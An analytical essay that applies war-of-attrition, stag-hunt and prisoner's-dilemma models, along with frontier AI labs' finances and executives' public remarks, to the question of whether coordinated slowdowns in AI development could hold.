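# Can coordinated slowdowns hold when frontier AI competition is a war of attrition?

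## What a war of attrition is, and what AI labs stand to lose by leaving

In game theory, a war of attrition is a contest in which each side uses up resources for as long as it stays in, and the last to leave wins the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith formulated the model in 1974 to describe conflicts between animals, and economists have since applied it to firms that lose money in a market too small for all of them. It may also describe frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and some of their leaders say publicly that they would like to go slower. Whether they could agree to slow down, and keep to it, depends a good deal on what kind of contest they are in.

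Suppose two companies, A and B, compete in a market that can support only one. Each loses $1 billion a month while both stay, and once one leaves, the other owns a business worth $20 billion. If B leaves after five months, both have lost $5 billion, but A now owns the $20 billion business. A loses money only for the months B stays, however long A was willing to continue. A company that threatens to stay for years therefore loses very little if its rival believes the threat and leaves early.

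An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own, and this game has several. In one, B is sure that A will stay for at least 20 months, so B leaves on the first day and A pays nothing. A second is the same with the companies swapped. In a third, neither company is sure how long the other will stay, and each leaves at random with a constant hazard rate, meaning the chance that it leaves in the next month given that it has not left yet. Each company's rate is just high enough to make the other indifferent between paying for another month and leaving. On average both end up with nothing, because together they spend as much on waiting as the prize is worth.

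In a simpler version of the game, each lab either leaves at once or stays for up to 30 months. If both leave at once, or both last the full 30 months, they split the market. Payoffs are in billions of dollars, with A's listed first.

| | B leaves | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **A stays** | 20, 0 | −20, −20 |

Each company wants to do the opposite of what the other does. But the table includes no further loss for a company that leaves, and frontier labs seem to believe there is one. If this exit loss is $50 billion, leaving against a rival who stays yields −50, which is worse than the −20 from staying. Staying is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither company leaves, and each spends $30 billion to end up with half the market.

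Frontier AI also differs from a pure war of attrition because a lab might win by reaching a milestone first, without having to outlast its rivals. For instance, it might build models that can develop their successors without human help, which people in the industry call "closing the loop". Frontier competition is probably a mixture of a race and a war of attrition. How much it resembles each depends on whether the loop closes fully, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called an unknown in January 2026.

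### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Journalists usually describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma rather than a war of attrition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the typical account, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither race. An agreement to slow down then needs enforcement for as long as it lasts, since each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

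*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong game for anyone who takes the danger seriously. In its model, each of two sides can build superintelligent AI or hold off. If neither builds, both get zero. If only one builds, it gains W and the other loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Whenever either side builds, the winner has a probability q of losing control of its system, in which case both sides suffer a much larger loss, D.

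Building alone beats a mutual pause only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means only if q is below W/(W + D). Let winning be worth 10 and catastrophe cost 90. The threshold is then 10%. With q at 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| q = 5% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

With q at 20%, it is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to stop if the other does and to race if the other races:

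| q = 20% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

The second table has two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one where they pause. Strictly speaking, a treaty would only have to make each side confident that the other had stopped, and would not need punishments. According to the essay, the practical difficulty is achieving that confidence.

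The essay responds to two writers who think such agreements are hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "breakout" is too easy, because a side that falls months behind may stay behind permanently. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, since a side that has not built the technology cannot hit back. But the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. The size of the loser's loss does not affect the threshold, because a side tempted to cheat is comparing two outcomes in which it has not lost.

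Fear of ruin makes it much harder for labs to reach the equilibrium in which both pause, though that equilibrium still exists. In the 20% table, pausing is the better bet for a lab that thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad (−50 instead of −10), the game is still a stag hunt, but that threshold rises to about 71%.

How far the model applies to real decision-makers is uncertain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, which would put them at or past the border in the example above. Nobody has measured the ratio of D to W for any real decision-maker. One reader of the essay pointed out that an ageing executive might see fast superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less forever, which would raise W considerably. If the value of winning exceeds the harm from losing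 and q is very low, both sides can prefer racing together to pausing together, which leaves them nothing to negotiate.

One way to tell the games apart in practice is to observe a lab that has proof that every rival has stopped. In a stag hunt, it stops too. In a prisoner's dilemma or a war of attrition, it carries on, though in a war of attrition it does so hoping that the rivals' stop is permanent. These last two games can be distinguished by how the lab reacts when a rival raises enough money to last for years. That news should make a lab in a war of attrition more willing to leave, but should make no difference to one in a prisoner's dilemma.

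The closest thing to direct testimony comes from the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2026, where Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage. According to the forum's transcript, Hassabis thought it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace", which he said "would require some coordination". Amodei, who expected powerful AI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

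Hassabis went further on another panel. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei made a weaker commitment, saying that he would prefer a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since called pacing "in everyone's interest", Axios reported.

Transformer reads the Davos remarks as an admission that the executives are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, but the remarks fit a stag hunt equally well, because a player in either game prefers that everybody stop and would say so. The moderators did not ask Hassabis whether he would hold back if all the others had stopped and nobody could punish him for carrying on. His answer would have helped show which game he is in. Amodei's remark about working things out with Hassabis does suggest that he sees the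 two labs as able to trust each other and sees China differently, but it is also an easy thing to say on a stage next to a competitor.

### Three ways to slow down

A pause is a temporary, reversible stop to capability development. The goal is the top-left cell of the tables above, and in a stag hunt a pause can hold if each lab can see that the others have stopped. A lab that would lose everything by being the only one to leave might lose little by pausing with all its rivals, provided that everyone restarts from roughly the same place.

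A capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable a model may be, and it can rise as safeguards improve. Labs keep selling, hiring and undercutting each other under a cap, so it limits the danger without ending the contest, and a lab can still go broke. Pauses and caps are both forms of pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work keeps up.

In a buyout, a rival leaves in return for money, shares or a role in the surviving company, which reduces its exit loss. Whether a buyout can work depends on how large that loss is before the payment. In the first example, the exit loss is $50 billion, and each company loses $20 billion if both stay. If B leaves, A is better off by $40 billion and B is worse off by $30 billion, so any payment between those two amounts suits both. If the exit loss is above $60 billion, B's leaving hurts B more than it helps A, and no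 such payment exists.

### What the labs earn, spend and owe

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides develop and sell frontier models. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its net loss rose to around $39 billion from $5 billion a year earlier, but Delo.ua's *Творець ChatGPT вийде на біржу зі збитком у 39 мільярдів доларів* attributes the increase to a change in the company's valuation, so the net loss is a poor measure of how much cash OpenAI burns.

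OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, with a target valuation of $1 trillion. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said in an April interview that public markets were attractive because they are "much bigger than the private markets" (Fortune, 2026). By August she was telling staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) adds that Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. In early December, amid reports that sales growth had stalled, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote a memo making "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). This measure gives more weight to revenue that arrives sooner, so a pause that delayed revenue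 would count against the company's main goal.

Anthropic's finances look quite different. At Davos, Amodei said its revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. The company still made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to its draft prospectus (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it.

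On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares and raised a further $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company above $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Scaling the opening valuation to the closing price makes the company worth about $1.75 trillion.

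But Anthropic has also committed to paying for computing power. Almazora puts the commitments at $518 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, refers to a "$441 billion asterisk" on the business. These figures are unlikely to all cover the same contracts. Even the lowest is about twice the cash Anthropic would hold after the listing, and the range equals six to twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

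Some of those promises are easier to get out of than their totals suggest. The investment firm InterCapital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so if Anthropic wanted to leave, it would owe less than $4 billion after giving notice. If other contracts have similar clauses, part of Anthropic's apparent debt is only an option to buy, and the company is less tied to the frontier than it seems.

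Google and Meta, by contrast, earn most of their money from advertising and would still have large businesses if they gave up frontier development. The moderator at Davos made the same distinction when she called Anthropic an "independent model maker", unlike Hassabis's lab, and asked whether such independent companies could last until the revenue came in. Google would probably survive leaving, but the loss would be heavy. Hassabis described DeepMind as the company's engine room, with its models going into products more and more quickly. If Google stopped building them, it might have to rent models from a competitor or lose searches to other services.

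### Is leaving fatal?

Anthropic's accounts alone do not show that leaving would kill the company. It has some $200 billion in cash and a profitable quarter behind it, so it could stop training new models and keep selling its existing ones, at least for a while. But its share price would collapse. The cash equals about an eighth of the market value at the first day's close, and nearly all the rest depends on models that Anthropic has not yet built. Announcing that it would never build them would wipe out most of that remaining value in an afternoon. The claim that "exit is fatal" is therefore close to a fact for shareholders, but for the company as an organisation that pays its staff and serves its customers, it is a forecast about how fast those customers would leave.

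OpenAI has less room to leave the contest. Its spending in 2025 exceeded its revenue by so much that it needed continued funding from investors, who fund it for its place at the frontier. But much of an AI lab's spending goes toward staying in the contest and would end if it left. Whether the remaining business could support itself depends on contracts that outsiders cannot read while the filing is confidential.

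Anthropic's plan depends on closing the loop, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out most pacing by Anthropic alone, since the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but wants other measures to apply across the industry. However, a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers fill the risk section with anything that might later support a lawsuit. Investors bought the shares even though the same document warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

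The experience of labs that fell behind is better evidence, and it points the other way. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months, and prediction markets marked the company down by only about 4% on the news. Google DeepMind seemed to lag OpenAI at the start of 2025, but a year later Hassabis was talking about being back at the top of the leaderboards. Meta trained new models after Llama 4, which its technology chief has called a "disappointment". None of these companies left the race, and two of them had advertising money to fall back on, so the cases do not show that leaving is safe. But they do count against the premise that makes slowing down look fatal, which is that a few months' lag is permanent.

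Whether a lab leaves also depends on who bears the loss and who makes the decision. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other stockholder matters. Anthropic's leaders could therefore accept a large fall in the share price if they judged it right, and outside shareholders could not easily vote them out.

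How long a lab stays in a war of attrition depends on what it believes it would lose by leaving, even if that belief is wrong. A lab that wrongly thinks leaving would destroy it will hold on just as long as a lab that is right, and its rivals will have to endure just as much to outlast it.

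## How long rivals hold out, and who leaves first

When two rivals are evenly matched and neither is sure what the other will do, a short calculation shows how long the contest lasts. Suppose two identical labs each lose c per year while both stay. The lab that outlasts the other gets a prize V, and the one that leaves suffers the exit loss X.

A lab that stays a little longer pays for the extra time and hopes that its rival leaves during it. If the rival does leave, the lab gets V instead of −X, so it is better off by V + X. Let h be the rival's concession rate, meaning the hazard rate at which it leaves. Staying then brings in h(V + X) per year on average and costs c. If the gain were larger than the cost, the lab would never leave, and if it were smaller, the lab would leave immediately. The lab is willing to leave at a random time only if the two are equal:

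h = c / (V + X)

Each lab leaves at rate h, so the first exit comes at rate 2h and the contest lasts (V + X)/(2c) years on average. Levin (2004) derives the rate the same way in the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, treating the prize as the difference between a player's payoffs from winning and losing.

Suppose competing costs each lab $10 billion a year (c) and the prize is worth $100 billion (V). If leaving costs nothing beyond the lost prize, each lab's concession rate is 10% a year and the contest lasts 5 years on average. If the exit loss is $400 billion, the rate falls to 2% and the average rises to 25 years, so each lab spends an average of $250 billion competing for a $100 billion prize. With the $400 billion exit loss, about 18% of contests end within 5 years, and one in ten lasts more than 57 years.

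As in the game without an exit loss, fighting is on average no better than leaving on the first day, which now yields −X. In the second example, a lab has an even chance of winning $100 billion or losing $400 billion and spends $250 billion fighting, so its average payoff is −$400 billion.

The cost c includes only what a lab would save by leaving. If half of the $10 billion goes to computing contracts that the lab must honour either way, c is $5 billion and the 25 years become 50. A contract that the lab can end at short notice, like Anthropic's with SpaceX, hardly lengthens the contest, because the lab can stop paying soon after it leaves.

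### Adding a disaster

Now suppose that, while both labs stay, there is a yearly chance λ of a disaster that costs each of them D and ends the contest, and that this danger disappears once either lab leaves. A lab hit by the disaster loses D, but it no longer has to worry about losing X. Compared with leaving, the disaster therefore makes it worse off by D − X, and the condition for indifference becomes

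h(V + X) = c + λ(D − X)

With a disaster that costs $400 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year, the two examples look like this:

| | X = 0 | X = $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Concession rate without the danger | 10% | 2% |
| Concession rate with the danger | 30% | 2% |
| Average time until an exit or a disaster | 1.5 years | 11 years |
| Chance that the disaster comes first | 8% | 56% |

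When D equals X, the danger does not hasten exit. A lab that expects to be ruined by leaving would lose no more in the disaster, so it behaves as if the 5% risk were zero. If the disaster costs $200 billion, the concession rate falls to zero and neither lab ever leaves. If it costs $800 billion, the rate is 6%, and the chance that the disaster strikes before either lab leaves falls to 29%.

So a lot depends on whose losses the decision-makers count. A company cannot lose more than its whole value, so if leaving the race would wipe out a lab, D cannot exceed X unless the lab's leaders also care about harm to other people. This is one reason it matters that Anthropic's founders and trust can overrule outside shareholders.

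The dollar amounts are invented, and the disaster term is an illustrative addition to the standard model rather than a published result. Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. In particular, the danger probably would not disappear when one lab left, because the survivor could keep building. A lab that left would give up the prize and still face some of the risk, so danger would do less to make labs leave sooner than the second equation implies.

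The calculation also ignores interest. In Levin's more general version, the yearly cost of waiting includes interest on whatever a player would receive by leaving. If leaving brings a loss, interest instead lowers the cost of waiting, because postponing a loss is worth something. The concession rate without a disaster becomes (c − rX)/(V + X), where r is the interest rate. With an exit loss of $400 billion, an interest rate of 1% lengthens the average contest from 25 years to about 42. At 2.5% or above, neither lab ever leaves. Companies burning through investors' money surely have a discount rate higher than that. The 25-year figure is therefore better read as a minimum for labs that believe leaving would cost them $400 billion whenever they did it.

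Finally, the labs are identical, their costs never change, and each sees immediately when the other leaves. The last assumption is also generous, since a lab could stop training models for some time before outsiders noticed.

### Does anyone really leave at random?

The idea of random exit times goes back to Maynard Smith (1974), who studied displays, which are contests without physical contact that the more persistent animal wins. If every animal in a population gave up after exactly ten minutes, one that waited slightly longer would win every time. A fixed waiting time therefore can't survive natural selection, and Maynard Smith concluded that persistence should vary widely, following a negative exponential distribution. A constant concession rate produces the same distribution.

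A lab's exit date can look random to a rival that cannot see its accounts, even when the lab chose the date deliberately. In Levin's version with private information, each player knows how much winning is worth to itself, but only the range of possible values for the other. Nobody randomises, and players who value the prize more hold out longer, so between otherwise identical rivals, the one that values it more wins.

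*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) shows that when both players know all the payoffs, most economic applications, not just simple examples, have an equilibrium in which one side leaves on the first day. There may also be a range of equilibria in which both leave at random times, differing in how likely one particular player is to leave at the very start. If both would rather reach the end of the contest than leave on the first day, they can also both stay until the end, as they did in the 30-month game with a $50 billion exit loss.

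Without further assumptions, the theory allows a contest of any length, including zero. The formula for h applies only if the labs have not settled who will give way. Labs that have spent tens of billions of dollars competing with each other clearly had not settled this at the start, so random exit seems to describe the past few years better. One lab could still convince the others at any time that it will not give way.

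### Which of two unequal labs leaves first

Suppose an independent lab would lose $400 billion by leaving, while a conglomerate with other businesses would lose only its chance at the prize. The cost and prize are as before, and both sides know these figures. If both leave at random, each must leave at a rate that makes the other indifferent between staying and leaving. The conglomerate will stay only if its rival has a 10% chance of leaving each year, while the independent lab needs only a 2% chance. The independent lab therefore leaves at the 10% rate and the conglomerate at the 2% rate. As a result, the independent lab leaves first in five contests out of six, even though it has far more to lose.

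Few economists believe this result. Levin calls a similar one strange, and McAfee (2000), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, calls it a defect of the theory. Economists usually fix it by assuming that each player has a small chance of being a type that never leaves. Ordinary players then have a reason to imitate that type, and a player with less at stake gives up sooner against a rival who might be one. Levin shows that there is only one equilibrium when there are two players, payoffs are known, and each player has some chance of being this type.

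Suppose each company in the example has a 1% chance of being a type that never leaves. By Levin's formula, the conglomerate then leaves on the first day with a probability of about 97%. This fits the intuition that companies with good alternatives will take them. But a conglomerate's advertising profits could pay for AI indefinitely, so its rivals might think it much more likely to stay forever. If they put its chance at 60% and the independent lab's still at 1%, the lab leaves on the first day instead, with a probability of about 87%. The order flips when the conglomerate's chance is around 40%. Whether Google would outlast Anthropic therefore depends on how each company's exit loss compares with its reputation for staying, and the model is very sensitive to reputation.

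Reputation can matter even more when players don't know how much their rivals value the prize. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) considers players whose valuations come from different distributions, so that one looks stronger before the contest begins. As the chance that a player must fight forever shrinks towards zero, the player who looks weaker almost always leaves immediately, even if it values the prize more. Myatt notes that this gives players an incentive to make themselves look stronger. A lab may say it can never leave for this reason, so such statements are poor evidence that it can't.

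*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) finds that the same repair leads back to the symmetric equilibrium if the two sides look alike in advance. This somewhat supports using the simple formula for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are at least similar kinds of company. But Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, prove that the repair selects a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit on how much a player might value winning. It is hard to say what that limit would be for a prize that some people think includes control of the most important technology in history.

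### Shrinking markets and crowded ones

Profit is a more ordinary reason why a company might never leave, as Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) suggest in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*. In their model, each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer the rival survives, the lower its costs probably are, so each firm becomes more pessimistic about outlasting the other. Some firms have costs so low that staying forever is best whatever the rival does. The possibility of facing such a firm is enough to leave the model with only one equilibrium.

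Ghemawat and Nalebuff's *Exit* (1985) finds that in a shrinking market, if firms have the same unit costs, the largest leaves first. A large plant needs more demand than a small one to cover its running costs, so as demand falls, there is a period when the small firm could make a profit alone but the large firm could not. The small firm is willing to accept some losses beforehand to reach that period. The large firm can foresee this, so it gains nothing by fighting through those losses and leaves before they start. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to when the market stops supporting both firms. Strong economies of scale can reverse the order, although in the paper's numerical examples the large firm may need a surprisingly big cost advantage.

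This result assumes that a firm must either keep all its capacity or close. *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) instead models firms that can shrink gradually. The large firms then cut capacity first, until they are the size of their smaller rivals. An AI lab can also rent less computing power without shutting down, so a large lab in a slump might shrink for years before it left.

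Most of these models have two players, but there are more than two frontier labs, and the market may have room for several. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) study contests in which N + K firms compete for N places. If a firm's costs stop when it leaves, the K − 1 firms that value winning least drop out immediately, and the long contest is among the remaining N + 1.

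Levin works through a case with three players and one prize, which each player values at somewhere between 0 and 1. Staying in costs 1 per unit of time, and players who leave keep paying half that until the contest ends. The first exit takes 1/24 of a unit of time on average. Completing the calculation gives 1/4 for the second, six times as long. How early weak competitors leave is therefore a poor guide to when a strong one will.

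Adding places can delay the last exit. With four identical labs and three places, each lab wins if any of the other three leaves, so each has reason to wait for another to go. With the earlier numbers and a $400 billion exit loss, the average wait is 37.5 years instead of 25.

Bulow and Klemperer's other case is a fight over a technical standard, in which a firm keeps losing money until the industry settles on one, even if the firm has given up on its own standard. When each firm exits then doesn't depend on how many others have left. Labs would be in a similar position if those that left would still suffer part of the harm from a disaster someone else caused. They would then drop out more slowly.

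### Limited money and changing conditions

The contests above can last longer than any competitor can fund. Suppose everyone knows that a lab will run out of money in three years and that its rival will not. If the lab stays, it pays for three years and then loses. Levin points out that it would do better to leave at the start, so a known budget limit should prevent the contest.

The outcome changes when budgets are private. In *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, richer players always fight, and poorer players also fight until their money runs out, to build a reputation for being rich. Outsiders can't tell the two apart until one collapses. This may be one reason it is hard to tell whether a lab with heavy losses has ample funds or is close to running out.

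Labs also choose their budgets by raising money and reserving computing power. In Foster's *Wars of Attrition with Endogenously Determined Budget Constraints* (2018), players first decide how much to invest in the contest. In the symmetric equilibrium, they pick amounts at random and plan to use them up. Preparation can also rule out the equilibria in which one side simply gives way. If each player has to pay in advance for the ability to stay, say by arranging a credit line, then according to *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) there is only one equilibrium, and it approaches the one with random exit as preparation gets cheaper. This is because nobody would pay for the ability to stay for decades if its rival were sure to leave on the first day. For AI, this suggests that labs raising large funding rounds expect their rivals to hold out.

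Conditions also change during the contest. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, model two firms whose profits rise and fall with the market and whose outside options, the amounts they would receive by leaving, differ. There is always an equilibrium in which the firm with the better outside option leaves once the market falls below a certain level. If the outside options are close enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the other firm leaves first. In both, the firms know in advance who will leave, so neither wastes money trying to outlast the other. This result is somewhat fragile, because Decamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, study a similar market and construct an equilibrium in which unequal firms do fight.

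A change that helps one competitor usually hurts another. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) studies this case. Its main example is a price war between two ride-sharing companies that don't know how their market shares will change or how much capital they can raise. In the only equilibrium, both companies fight while conditions are fairly balanced, and one gives up when conditions have moved far enough against it. Either company can win, and both have good reasons to stay until then.

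As Gieczewski points out, the two explanations for a long contest differ in what happens when a company credibly reveals its accounts. The disclosure could end the contest immediately if the rivals are bluffing about their strength, but it should change nothing if they are gambling on an uncertain future that they all see equally well. Anthropic made this kind of disclosure in its prospectus, and none of its main rivals has left since. So far the contest looks more like a gamble than a bluff, though it is early and only one of the companies has published its accounts.

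### What changes when the market is growing

Several of these results depend on a market that is not growing, but AI revenue is growing quickly. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's argument works backwards from a time when the large firm could not survive even without competitors. Nobody can name such a date for AI, so there is no reason to expect the largest lab to leave first. If demand did collapse, their argument would predict that the labs with the biggest fixed commitments leave first. But a model costs roughly the same to train however many customers it has, so economies of scale are strong and could easily cause smaller labs to leave first instead.

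Competition in a growing market may not meet the definition of a war of attrition. Hendricks and colleagues require that the payoff from leaving fall over time, so that a player who has to leave would rather leave early. Anthropic, however, could leave today with far more cash than it had a year ago. It is also profitable, so its c may now be negative, in which case the formula for h no longer applies. In Fudenberg and Tirole's terms, Anthropic looks like a firm that will stay forever.

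*A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) analyses a game in which waiting is profitable. Two shops each hold old stock that they can sell at a profit at the old price, and each would like the other to raise its price first. Waiting too long is risky, because a shop that is still cheap after its rival has raised prices may run out of stock. Shrinking stock, rather than accumulated losses, therefore limits how long the shops wait. The paper mentions reserved AI computing power as another possible example. A profitable lab can likewise wait until something it depends on runs out, without losses pushing it to leave.

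OpenAI was still running large losses in 2025, so it probably has a positive c. In a market with room for only one lab, it would do best to leave immediately if it were sure that Anthropic never would. It has stayed, which suggests that it thinks Anthropic might leave, expects the market to support both labs, or expects to become profitable. Its staying is therefore little evidence about the size of its exit loss.

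Firms in a growing market may also prefer to let a rival go first. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two firms deciding when to enter such a market, where the innovator and the imitator face different costs. The firms either race to be first or each wait for the other to invest, and waiting is more likely when demand is very uncertain. If labs could copy each new generation of models cheaply, they might slow down without any agreement, because each would prefer that another lab pay for the next one.

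The prediction that labs hold out longer when they would lose more by leaving applies best to frontier AI, because it requires only that leaving involve a loss. Georgiadis and colleagues' result should also apply, since the market in their model can grow for years before it shrinks. Their result implies that in a severe slump, Google or Meta would leave before OpenAI or Anthropic, because Google and Meta have other businesses to return to. Budget limits could reverse that order, since independent labs need investors most when investors are least willing to pay. OpenAI seems more likely to run short of money before Google or Meta chooses to leave. This is much less clear for Anthropic, which has large cash reserves.

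Labs can also choose how hard to compete, which the basic model leaves out. McAfee described Netscape as "fighting for its life" in web browsers against Microsoft, which won even though it could have lost that market and still had its other businesses. In McAfee's model, the contest is a tug of war in which the side that spends more in each round moves the front line forward, and losing is worse than never finishing. Spending tends to rise as either side gets close to victory. But both sides can also stop spending in equilibrium while the line is somewhere in the middle, so that neither wins or loses. If AI competition works like this, labs would find it easier to keep to a slowdown before any of them is close to closing the loop.

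## When stopping is final and the disaster is shared

In the previous section's calculation, the danger disappeared as soon as one lab left. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a more realistic case, in which the danger lasts until both labs have stopped. Drew Fudenberg of MIT also co-wrote the 1986 model of exit from a duopoly, and Andrew Koh is an economist at Columbia. They start from Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks at Davos and ask why coordination is hard for labs that would all prefer to slow down.

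The model has two identical labs. Each improves its technology at the same steady pace until it stops, after which it can never restart. A lab that has stopped keeps selling what it has already built, but its profits shrink for as long as its rival keeps improving. A lab that stays in the race risks a disaster that would end both labs' profits forever. This risk replaces the money a lab would lose by waiting in the basic war of attrition, since development here costs nothing. While either lab is still developing, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced the leading lab is. It drops to zero once both have stopped, because the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. It is as if the disaster happens when either lab crosses a hidden threshold.

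Suppose a lab's rival is standing still, and another month of development would permanently raise the lab's profits by 3%. The lab should continue if that month carries a 2% chance of disaster, but stop if the chance is 4%. The interest rate makes no difference, because the gain and the loss both apply to the whole stream of future profits. The model assumes that this trade-off gets worse as the technology advances, so there is a single point at which the lab would want to stop.

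### Where the race ends if everyone can see

If each lab instantly sees the other stop, every equilibrium ends between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the point where a monopolist, meaning a lab whose rival never started, would stop. The ceiling is the point where a lab level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would make no further progress. That belief is too optimistic because the rival is still improving, so a lab that wants to stop even under this assumption has no good reason to continue.

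The proof that neither lab goes past the ceiling works backwards from the last lab to stop. If B stops when the race reaches the ceiling, A faces the choice that defines the ceiling, because its rival is standing still, so A stops too. If B stopped earlier, A's reason to continue past the ceiling is no stronger, under the model's assumption that progress is worth at least as much to a lab when its rival is more advanced.

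Now suppose both labs are still developing when they reach the ceiling. If A stops, B sees this and immediately stops too, for the reason just given. The danger ends and A keeps its current profits for good. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B stands still, and by the definition of the ceiling even that is worse for A than stopping. So A stops. A race must pass through the ceiling to get beyond it, so no equilibrium goes further. The argument extends to any number of labs, because each lab that stops knows the others will see it.

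The floor holds because the last lab to stop gains at least as much from progress as a monopolist would, so it goes at least as far. The labs could fall short of the floor only by stopping at the same moment, and then either would do better to continue a little longer alone. They have the same incentive everywhere below the ceiling, so two labs can't keep an agreement to stop together before they reach it. They can stop at different times before the ceiling, or together at it. If a lab loses enough by falling behind, they stop together at the ceiling in every equilibrium.

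Going to the ceiling can be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the labs split a market according to how advanced they are, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each unit of progress. For a typical set of values, the formulas give a floor of 1.9 units and a ceiling of 3.5. The chance of disaster is 44% before the labs reach the floor and 78% before they reach the ceiling. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values, both labs go all the way to the ceiling.

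Real labs are also probably nowhere near the ceiling. If better models caused all of Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 and profits rose in step, a lab that cared only about profit would keep going unless the chance of disaster was above 31% per quarter. If better models caused only a quarter of the growth, the threshold would still be about 9% per quarter, far more than most people who worry about AI would estimate. Below the ceiling, a lab wants to continue even if its rival has stopped, so seeing the rival stop does not help.

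Labs whose leaders care about more than profit would stop sooner. Fudenberg and Koh's next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), notes that restraint is easier to support if firms count any of the losses to society. If a lab's leaders counted harm to everyone else equal to nine times the lab's value, they would stop at about a tenth of the danger at which they would stop if they counted only the lab's own losses. The rest of the model applies to labs that have reached the ceiling, either because the danger is very high or because their leaders count other people's losses.

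### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a lab learns that its rival has stopped only after a lag. The news arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always correct, but a lab that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped.

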